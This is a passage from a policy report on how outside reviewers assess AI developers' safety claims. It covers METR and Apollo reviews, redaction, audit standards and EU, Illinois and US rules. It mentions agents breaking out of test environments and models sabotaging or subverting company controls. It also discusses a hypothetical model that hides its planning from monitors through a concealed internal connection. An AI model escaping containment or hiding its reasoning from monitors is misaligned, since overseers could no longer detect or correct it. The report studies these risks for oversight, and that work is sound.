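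Critics argue that these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning the September pledge. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the terms unacceptable. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

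The criticism is correct about the present terms, since Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI can reply that this is only a first phase and that no one forced it to begin. Transluce expects a deeper assessment to follow in early 2027. The limit on publishing may matter more than the limits on access. Transluce can't write about unreleased models, and outsiders most need its findings on those models because they can't test them themselves.

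### Where non-public evidence changed the verdict

| Review | Verdict | Part played by non-public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1, October 2025 | Low risk | METR needed it to extend the verdict to Opus 4.1 |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Very low risk, with some weak steps in the argument | The redacted passages mattered little; weeks of public use raised METR's confidence |
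| Automated research, May 2026 | Inadequate argument, but very low risk | METR relied on its own tests and the public record instead |
| Agents at four companies, May 2026 | Small rogue deployments plausible, highly robust ones not | METR could not have tested the companies' internal models without it |
| Automated research, November 2026 | Low risk, but a warning threshold plausibly crossed | It probably explains the disagreement about the threshold |
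| Speed of research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Progress about twice as fast as before | It raised the estimate and supported much of the conclusion |

In the earlier reviews, confidential evidence mostly added details. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were public models, so METR could test them itself and see what happened when millions of people used them. By late 2026 the most important questions concerned models that only employees could use, and the public record was a much poorer guide. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. That argument is very hard to defend when the unreleased models are included. Adding the newest of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

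None of METR's reviews overturned a developer's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was low. Those conclusions may have been right, and the absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that they were. But developers choose which arguments to submit, and a developer that expected to fail might not ask for a review. METR's criticism affected the supporting arguments more than the conclusions. Anthropic corrected several problems in its first sabotage report, and it prepared a new version of its argument about automated research after METR found the earlier one inadequate.

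### Whether anyone saw the architecture or training method

In 2025 METR read the passages on training methods that Anthropic had cut from the public sabotage report, and asked whether training could have distorted the model's written reasoning. In 2026 it saw measurements from Anthropic's training runs, which can show how quickly a model improved without showing exactly how Anthropic trained it. The reviewers of gpt-oss learned how OpenAI had retrained the models to be dangerous. They did not need special access to the architecture because OpenAI was about to publish it.

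METR's summaries of the evidence it received from Anthropic mention neither source code nor a diagram of the network. METR could test Opus 4 and judge Anthropic's account of what the model could hide, but it apparently could not compare that account with the program that ran the model. If the fictional developer offered the same access, a reviewer could question its engineers about the hidden connection but would have to take their word that it did not exist.

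OpenAI's pilots may go further. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that assessors may receive source code, depending on what each assessment needs. One of the four claims that Apollo will assess, that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's controls, is very close to the fictional developer's claim. OpenAI's list of materials for the first stage of Apollo's work includes training data, records of changes to training, and unreleased models, but not source code. Apollo will address detectable reasoning in its second report, and by then it could ask to read the code that passes data between the layers. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could publish that it had been unable to settle the question.

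## What readers can infer from a review they cannot check

An insurer deciding whether to cover the fictional AI developer will probably never see the developer's source code or training records. If the developer has also cut the evidence from the published review, the insurer has only the reviewer's word. To decide how much to trust it, the insurer has to ask what the reviewer would have written if the system had been unsafe, because approval is weak evidence of safety if the reviewer would have approved an unsafe system too.

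### What a pass is worth

Suppose that before any review, the insurer thinks the system has an 80% chance of being safe. Out of 1,000 such systems, 800 would be safe. A sound reviewer passes 90% of safe systems and, because some faults are hard to find, 30% of unsafe ones. It would therefore pass 720 safe systems and 60 unsafe ones. Of those 780 systems, 92% are safe, so a pass raises the insurer's confidence from 80% to 92%.

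A captured reviewer, whose judgement has come to serve the developer, might pass the same 720 safe systems but also 160 of the 200 unsafe ones. A pass from this reviewer raises confidence only to 82%, even if a sound reviewer would have written an identical report. An insurer who thinks the reviewer is equally likely to be sound or captured should be 87% confident that a system that passes is safe.

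The reviewer's record can help the insurer decide which kind it is dealing with. In May 2026 METR published a finding that Anthropic had not adequately supported one of its conclusions. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a developer in public, but weaker evidence that it would publish a verdict of "unsafe", because METR still agreed that the risk was low.

### When no verdict appears

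The sound reviewer would fail 80 safe systems and 140 unsafe ones. If the developer vetoes every unfavourable report, readers who know that a review took place can infer from the missing report that the verdict was bad. Only 80 of the 220 failed systems are safe, so these readers' confidence that the system is safe should fall to 36%, just as if they had read the verdict. Readers who don't know about the review stay at 80%.

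| What readers see | Safe systems that fit | Unsafe systems that fit | Chance the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pass from a sound reviewer | 720 | 60 | 92% |
| A pass from a captured reviewer | 720 | 160 | 82% |
| Nothing, after an announced review | 80 | 140 | 36% |
| Nothing, when readers think a secret review as likely as not | 440 | 170 | 72% |
| Nothing, when readers have no reason to suspect a review | 800 | 200 | 80% |

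The last three rows assume a sound reviewer and a developer that publishes every pass.

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed how this kind of secrecy can fail. If buyers know that a seller has the facts, they assume the worst when the seller stays silent, so all but the worst sellers disclose them. Real buyers can be less suspicious. In a study of 1,303 widely released films, published in 2012, Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo found that films withheld from critics before release earned 10% to 30% more than comparable films, apparently because some filmgoers did not take the missing reviews as a bad sign.

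A developer that wants readers to trust its reviews should therefore announce each one before it begins. It should also give a publication date, because a report may fail to appear for harmless reasons. If that happened to one report in five, a missing report would lower confidence only to 60%. A regular timetable would make a missing report easier to notice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends that reviewers working inside developers publish detailed reports at least quarterly.

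Secret reviews can also make a published pass weaker evidence of safety. Suppose the developer quietly hires three sound reviewers and publishes only a favourable report. If the reviewers err independently, almost every safe system and 66% of unsafe ones would get a pass from at least one reviewer. A system with a published pass would then have an 86% chance of being safe, instead of 92%.

In early 2026, METR offered companies the option to withdraw without public notice, which creates a similar gap. Readers know that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI stayed to the end, but they can't tell whether a fifth company joined and left. Naming the participants at the start would have solved this, though it might have discouraged some of them from joining.

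### Vetoes and redactions in practice

When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR disclosed this and said it was not true of any other report on its website. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what METR had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected the conclusions. METR had said the same in the post, but because OpenAI had to approve it, readers could not be sure METR would have been free to write the opposite.

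Anthropic had a veto over the October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues and did not use it. An unused veto makes a published verdict less reliable only if the reviewer softened the draft to avoid a veto, or if the developer suppressed other reviews that readers don't know about. Reviewers can deal with the second problem by insisting, before they start, on the right to announce that a review took place and that the developer blocked its publication.

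A redaction does less damage than a veto because the verdict still appears, but it prevents outsiders from catching the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose outsiders who saw the evidence would expose half of the unsafe systems a reviewer had passed and would never wrongly condemn a safe one. If a system passed by a captured reviewer survived their scrutiny, the chance that it was safe would rise from 82% to 90%. For a sound reviewer, it would rise from 92% to 96%. Readers therefore lose the most from redaction when they doubt the reviewer.

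A *redaction statement* can make up for some of what readers lose when they cannot check a review. The most useful kind says whether the developer removed anything, what sort of material it was and which conclusions depend on it. Readers still have to take the statement on trust, but it tells them where the gaps are. If two of a review's ten findings rest on hidden evidence, outsiders can check the other eight. Errors in those eight would be a reason to doubt the remaining two as well. Finding no errors would be weaker evidence that the remaining two are sound, because the developer chose which evidence to hide and may have hidden the weakest.

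### METR's terms since October 2026

On 14 October 2026 METR published its approach to risk assessment, including the transparency terms it applied at Anthropic. Under these terms, a developer can redact any non-public fact about its systems, but it can't stop METR from telling readers that an important finding rests on something they haven't seen.

METR used that right in both reports it published on 5 November. In its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research, METR said it had described every redaction important to its conclusions. In the other report, on how fast that research was moving, METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk but not most of the key evidence. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic had said it could not publish everything relevant to safety and would instead have evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Readers of the report on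 research speed received the conclusions and a description of much of the evidence.

METR recommends assessments that are meant to give the public more evidence on three subjects. Reviewers would examine a developer's internal incidents and whether training may be hiding signs of worse behaviour, whether AI agents inside the company could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up development. An insurer could use the findings to set a premium, but METR does not offer them as assurance that a developer is safe.

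Reviewers have good reasons not to guarantee that a system is safe. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. The methods are also immature. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. A reviewer who can't measure a danger reliably can report what it looked for and found, but can't honestly guarantee that the danger is absent.

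### How financial auditors handle missing evidence

Financial auditors have detailed rules for this situation, set out internationally in ISA 705 and for listed American companies in AS 3105. Both standards distinguish accounts the auditor knows to be wrong from accounts the auditor could not check. Under ISA 705, the form of the opinion also depends on whether the problem is *pervasive*, meaning roughly that it affects the accounts as a whole.

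| | Important but confined to one part | Important and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If a company won't let its auditor count the stock in one of its ten warehouses, the auditor might give a *qualified opinion*, which accepts the accounts "except for" the possible effects of that gap and explains the reason. If the company withheld most of its bank records, the auditor would issue a *disclaimer*, declining to give any opinion.

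Before disclaiming an opinion because managers obstructed the work, an auditor following ISA 705 must ask them to lift the restriction, then tell the people who oversee them, usually the board, and look for the evidence elsewhere. If the effects of the missing evidence could still be pervasive, the auditor must resign where that is practical and legal, and otherwise disclaim. Under the simpler rule in AS 3105, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim when a client significantly restricts the audit.

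A reviewer of AI safety claims could adopt much of this. If the fictional developer refused to show anyone its code, the reviewer might be unable to establish P1, that the reasoning that matters appears in the text. The developer's whole claim depends on P1, so the gap is pervasive, and the reviewer should disclaim an opinion rather than publish a favourable verdict "except for P1". ISA 705 also stops auditors from combining a disclaimer on the accounts with a clean opinion on one part of them, because readers might remember only the clean opinion. Reporting in a headline that readers of the text catch 99% of harmful plans would mislead in the same way if the reviewer didn't know whether real plans appear in the text at all.

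Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI already resemble the audit rules. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, each of Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess. If OpenAI won't formally confirm something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report's conclusions.

But the rules cover evidence withheld from the auditor, so they help little when the reviewer saw the evidence and the public did not. An auditor can give a clean opinion based on working papers that shareholders never see. By the same standard, Anthropic's redactions would not have required METR to qualify its November findings. METR would have had to do that only if it could not obtain important evidence itself.

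Shareholders can accept this partly because accounting standards define what accounts should contain, and official inspectors can read the working papers. Cotra argues that AI has no equivalent of accounting standards, since companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that can be cleanly verified or refuted. She worries that people talk of "auditing" such claims before the science can support it, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. A disclaimer also has less effect in AI. American regulators generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has disclaimed an opinion on them, whereas an AI developer can often carry on as before.

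### A request from Parliament

On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's assessment. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the committee gave the company until 4 December to supply it or explain each redaction.

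Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. In the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White gave the same reason for all the redactions, that the material was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White also conceded the main objection: "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

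The committee replied within the day. In a letter with the same title, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that a committee could still see it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. White's letter is weak evidence for that, because a company would refuse to publish its research methods whether it feared a dangerous race or wanted to protect its lead. Anthropic's answer to the second request will be more revealing, because neither motive is a strong reason to withhold the evidence from people who don't build AI and can keep it secret.

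### Showing the evidence to someone else

Keeping METR's report secret may be harder for a parliament than for a reviewer. A developer can sue a reviewer who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but parliamentary privilege protects British MPs from being sued over what they reveal in Parliament. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a Californian court had sealed, and published about 250 pages of them. Unlike that committee, Byrne has offered confidentiality, but Anthropic could reasonably ask for more than a promise. In 2016 the British government let MPs read confidential texts from trade talks between the European Union and the United States in a secure reading room, and a similar room would suit the METR report.

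The MPs would also need help to understand what they read, since both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. The AI Security Institute could read the full report and advise the committee on whether METR's conclusions follow. According to White's letter, the institute already works with Anthropic on the safety and security of its models. That relationship should make the company more willing to trust the institute, but it also makes the institute less independent.

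Another option is a second reviewer under the same confidentiality terms as METR. In the insurer's example, a second pass from a sound reviewer would raise confidence from 92% to 97% if the first reviewer was also sound, and from 82% to 93% if the first was captured. A second opinion therefore adds more when people doubt the first. These figures assume the two reviewers err independently. If both relied on the same faulty measurements from the developer, the second pass would add very little.

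Anthropic's objection to publication applies much less to a second reviewer working on Anthropic's premises. That reviewer would also be better placed than a committee of MPs to repeat METR's calculations. MPs, though, can question the company in public and don't rely on it for future invitations.

Developers could also later release the evidence they redacted. Training methods go out of date quickly, so a passage that would help a rival today may be of little use in two years. By then the evidence would be too old to guide decisions about the models it described, but readers could check whether the reviewer had judged it fairly and adjust their trust in the reviewer's next verdict. The developer could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report on the day the redacted version came out, so that readers could later confirm that nobody had altered the passages.

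## What laws and official agreements require

Anthropic voluntarily invited METR to do its review, but governments are now starting to set rules for such reviews. How much a rule helps a relying party depends on whether the developer must have an outside reviewer, what that reviewer must see, what counts as independence, and who reads the result.

| | Outside reviewer? | What the reviewer must see | Test of independence | Who must get the result |
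|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Yes, but the promise is voluntary | No rule | None | A committee of the company's board |
| EU Code of Practice | Usually, for companies that sign | Enough of the model and its records to test it | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | The European Commission, and sometimes the public in summary |
| California's SB 53 | No | No rule | None | The public learns how the developer used outsiders, if it did |
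| New York's RAISE Act | No | No rule | None | As in California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | No financial interest in each other, and no fee that depends on the result | State officials, and the public in redacted form |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon were not among them. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the two-page text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

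1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

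The accord calls for an outside reviewer but lets the company decide what the reviewer sees, and it sets no test of independence. Desai describes how a company could exploit these gaps, by hiring a firm that helped design the controls or by agreeing on a scope that leaves out the main risks. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, but only the board committee has to receive the auditor's report.

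*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. However, the signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

The first deadlines were announced on 3 December, after the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors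 to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Under these dates, a company can hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early can preserve evidence and learn how the company works, but if it spends January helping to write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The hiring deadline may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already work with outside evaluators.

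### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with *systemic risk*, to evaluate them and try to make them misbehave. Developers may use their own staff for this, so the Act does not flatly require an outside reviewer.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further by requiring signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. Signing is voluntary, and a company that signs can use the Code to show that it complies with the Act. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A company that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether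 the risk is acceptable.

The Code has the most detailed rules on access for evaluators. It says they should get adequate time, and suggests at least 20 working days in most cases. Where appropriate, they should also get information about the training data and access to the model's internal activity. The developer may not store or analyse the evaluators' questions without their permission. At the fictional AI developer, such access could let an evaluator measure how much reasoning the model does without writing it down. But the Code gives evaluators no general right to read source code, which is where the hidden feedback connection would be easiest to find.

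The results go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The public gets a summary only when it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and the developer can remove trade secrets from it.

The Commission can also review models itself. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the model complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the model's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint independent experts who have no ties to any AI developer. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the rules now in force, the evaluation power could most directly establish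 whether P1 is true. P1 is the fictional developer's premise that the reasoning that matters appears in the text.

#### The research exemption

It is less clear how far these powers apply to a developer's internal work. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. In October 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments, The Next Web reported that some lawyers thought this exemption covered such testing.

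The lawyers' reading follows the plain words of the exemption and serves a sound purpose. If researchers had to produce the full set of safety documents for every experiment on an unfinished model, they would run fewer experiments, including ones that look for dangers.

The exemption may not apply, for two reasons. First, it excludes testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is certainly acting in the real world. But the developers meant these tests to be simulations, so a court would have to decide whether the exemption depends on what they intended or on what happened. Second, a developer's duties may cover the whole life of a model that it eventually sells, including its training. These duties would then apply to early versions of a released product, but not to a model that the developer never releases.

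The dispute over models that stay inside a company is about a passage in the Act's preamble. Under that passage, the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for a public chatbot might well be essential to it. If courts ruled otherwise, the Commission would have the least power over internal models, which outsiders already know the least about.

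### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and place their heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year. Those companies must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers describe this commitment themselves and that neither law requires an audit. A developer might therefore satisfy that part of the law with a framework that gives outsiders almost nothing to do.

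A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits, but the governor vetoed it. A draft of the state's SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that clause before the final vote.

Illinois enacted the first American audit requirement in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, uses the same definitions and thresholds as the other two laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this shared approach a common state-level model. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to judge whether it has substantially complied with the Act.

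The auditor must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and can ban copying and restrict note-taking. These are the terms of supervised on-site reading, so the auditor may later be unable to show anyone the evidence for a conclusion. The Act reduces this problem by requiring the report to describe the methods and the kind of information reviewed. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

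Illinois's independence rule mainly concerns money. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The rule may also be hard to apply. Accenture has no publicly known stake in Anthropic, but the two run a joint business, and Illinois has not yet decided whether that counts as a financial interest.

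Two law firms differ on whether the state receives the full audit report. Latham & Watkins writes that the developer sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) distinguishes the redacted version for the public from "the audit report" for the state. Unless officials receive the full report, they could catch a developer that redacted an unfavourable finding only by noticing that something was missing and asking for it.

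Only the attorney general can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the first fine would be at most 0.002% of revenue, whereas the EU's limit would be 3%, or $1.5 billion. Publicity and lawsuits may worry developers more. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report could become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in court, and advises them to consider which parts of the process might be protected by legal privilege. A client that took this advice too far would keep its most useful documents with its lawyers, and the auditor might never see them.

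### Proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no equivalent law. The proposals differ most over whether the government should conduct reviews itself or rely on private evaluators.

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed, which could include code, training data, weights and architecture details. Anyone who deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill would require developers to disclose more to reviewers than any other American proposal. It would also put many developers' secrets in one department, making it a prime target for spies.

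The VET AI Act, introduced in 2024 by Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators. The bill would begin to define what makes an evaluator competent and independent, but it would not require anyone to hire one.

The FRONTIER Act is a more recent bill. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls it a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. After an accident, investigators can't recreate a training log that nobody kept. British rail investigators faced a similar problem when they looked for the Cambrian line's lost database.

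In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had written and was circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

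The argument against requiring licences is that very few groups can evaluate the leading models, and a slow licensing office could shut out the small non-profits that have done most of the work so far, leaving it to large consultancies. But without a licence or some other check, a developer could hire anyone who called themselves an evaluator. Safety advocates also objected that the draft was weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic has a clear interest here because it would choose from the unlicensed evaluators, though its own published criteria for evaluators are stricter than the accord's.

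Latham & Watkins reports that an executive order Trump signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary federal review of new models. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of its own Act only if the state agency found the federal standards substantially equivalent.

### Checking the promise or checking the system

The Illinois audit is a version of the *third-party compliance review* that Aidan Homewood and colleagues described in 2025, in which an outsider checks whether an AI company is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues argued that such reviews would make companies keep their promises more often and give others a reason to believe them. They also listed drawbacks, including security risks, expense and damage to the company's reputation, which they thought practices from other industries could reduce. In 2024, Anthropic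 had already promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to have an outsider review each year whether it had kept its main procedural commitments.

Suppose the fictional developer's framework says that staff will test each model for dangerous biological knowledge before release, and that software will read all of the model's written reasoning. A compliance reviewer would check the dates of the test and the release, who approved the result, and whether the monitoring software ever stopped. The developer would pass if the records were in order.

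The test might still be too easy, and the model might be planning through a hidden connection that the software can't read. The compliance reviewer would have no reason to look for that connection unless the framework promised there wasn't one. A safety reviewer would start from the harm and ask whether P1 was true. In the engineers' terms, a compliance review is a kind of verification that uses the company's framework as the specification, and it doesn't include validation.

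Checking whether a company kept its safety promises has the advantage of producing clear answers. Two competent reviewers should agree on whether a test came before a release, but they may disagree for good reasons about whether a model would deceive its users. Accountants and lawyers can do much of the work, so the shortage of AI experts matters less. A broken promise is also useful evidence, because a company that skips a test it designed may be careless in places nobody has checked.

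The main objection is that developers write the standards they are held to. In California and Illinois, a large developer breaks the law if it violates its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. A framework that says "we will conduct appropriate testing" is almost impossible to violate. Legislators can limit this problem by specifying what a framework must contain. Illinois, for instance, requires developers to define thresholds for catastrophic risk, though developers choose the thresholds, and to assess the risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

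The accord's third layer has the same weakness, since its auditor judges whether controls are "operating as intended". A poorly conceived control can operate as intended and still fail to prevent harm. An insurer who reads that a developer passed either audit should therefore ask to see what the developer promised.

### Who should oversee the reviewers

All these rules depend on someone being able to tell a good reviewer from a bad one. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of firms that meet Illinois's conditions, because financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience. Other states have begun developing ways to choose auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California enacted two measures in 2026. One has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for AI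 auditors. The other creates a public registry and bans unregistered firms from offering AI audits, though someone must still judge whether the registered firms are good. Virginia ordered a study of how to license AI auditors.

#### A public body

The usual model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American accounting firms. Before Congress created it, the firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean review shortly before the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen. The board registers firms, sets their standards, reads their working papers and can punish them. Its money comes from a compulsory levy instead of fees that a firm could withhold.

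Evidence suggests that inspection changes what auditors do. Some countries refused to let the board inspect their accounting firms, so in a 2016 study Phillip Lamoreaux was able to compare foreign auditors of American-listed companies by whether the board could inspect them. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its controls. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, because the countries that refused may have differed in other ways, but it fits the results from Gujarat.

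The main objection is that an inspector needs a standard to inspect against, and AI still lacks one. Krywko reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A public body might make this year's tests compulsory and still be enforcing them after models have learned to recognise them. This is a strong objection to a board that prescribes tests, but a much weaker one to a board that checks facts, such as whether a reviewer searched the source code as claimed and whether the developer made the reviewer drop a finding.

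#### Private accreditation

Under private accreditation, a specialist organisation examines a reviewing firm's staff, methods and handling of conflicts of interest, and can withdraw its approval. Thousands of testing laboratories are already accredited this way under international standards. Desai argues that accreditation adds a check on competence and impartiality, citing a new scheme that combines a conventional audit of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Private accreditation can begin without new legislation, and a private body can revise its methods in weeks. AVERI, the non-profit that has tested a Google model in a secure enclave, is also working on auditing standards, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

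Accreditors usually depend on fees from the reviewers they accredit, so they face the same conflict of interest as reviewers paid by developers. If several accreditors compete, reviewers can choose the least strict. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. For example, an early version of California's bill on auditing standards would have given developers with a private certificate a defence against some injury lawsuits. A victim would then have had to overcome a certificate based on evidence the victim could not read.

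#### Government evaluators

A government's own experts could repeat part of a private reviewer's work, or do the whole review. The best argument for using them is that some reviews require state secrets. To judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon, a reviewer has to know how to build one, and governments share that knowledge with very few people. Officials also don't depend on fees from the company they review, and a legislature can give them the power to demand documents. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can attract people with the technical skill.

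Governments have their own interests in AI, though. They buy it for their armed forces, want their own companies to beat foreign ones, and may not welcome a finding that slows them down. The White House, which would oversee federal evaluators, has told developers to police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms of the September meeting as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An evaluator inside such an administration could find a serious fault and be unable to publish it. Staffing could also be a problem, as it was at the FAA.

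The public body seems best suited to overseeing private reviewers, because it can have both legal powers and some independence from the current government. Accreditation could begin sooner, and government experts could handle questions that require classified knowledge. Whichever body oversees reviewers will need the right to read their files, but the confidentiality agreements that reviewers now sign with developers could prevent that.

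The American accounting board had the same problem in China, where the authorities kept its inspectors out for more than a decade. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept refusing access, and in 2022 the board announced that it had complete access for the first time.
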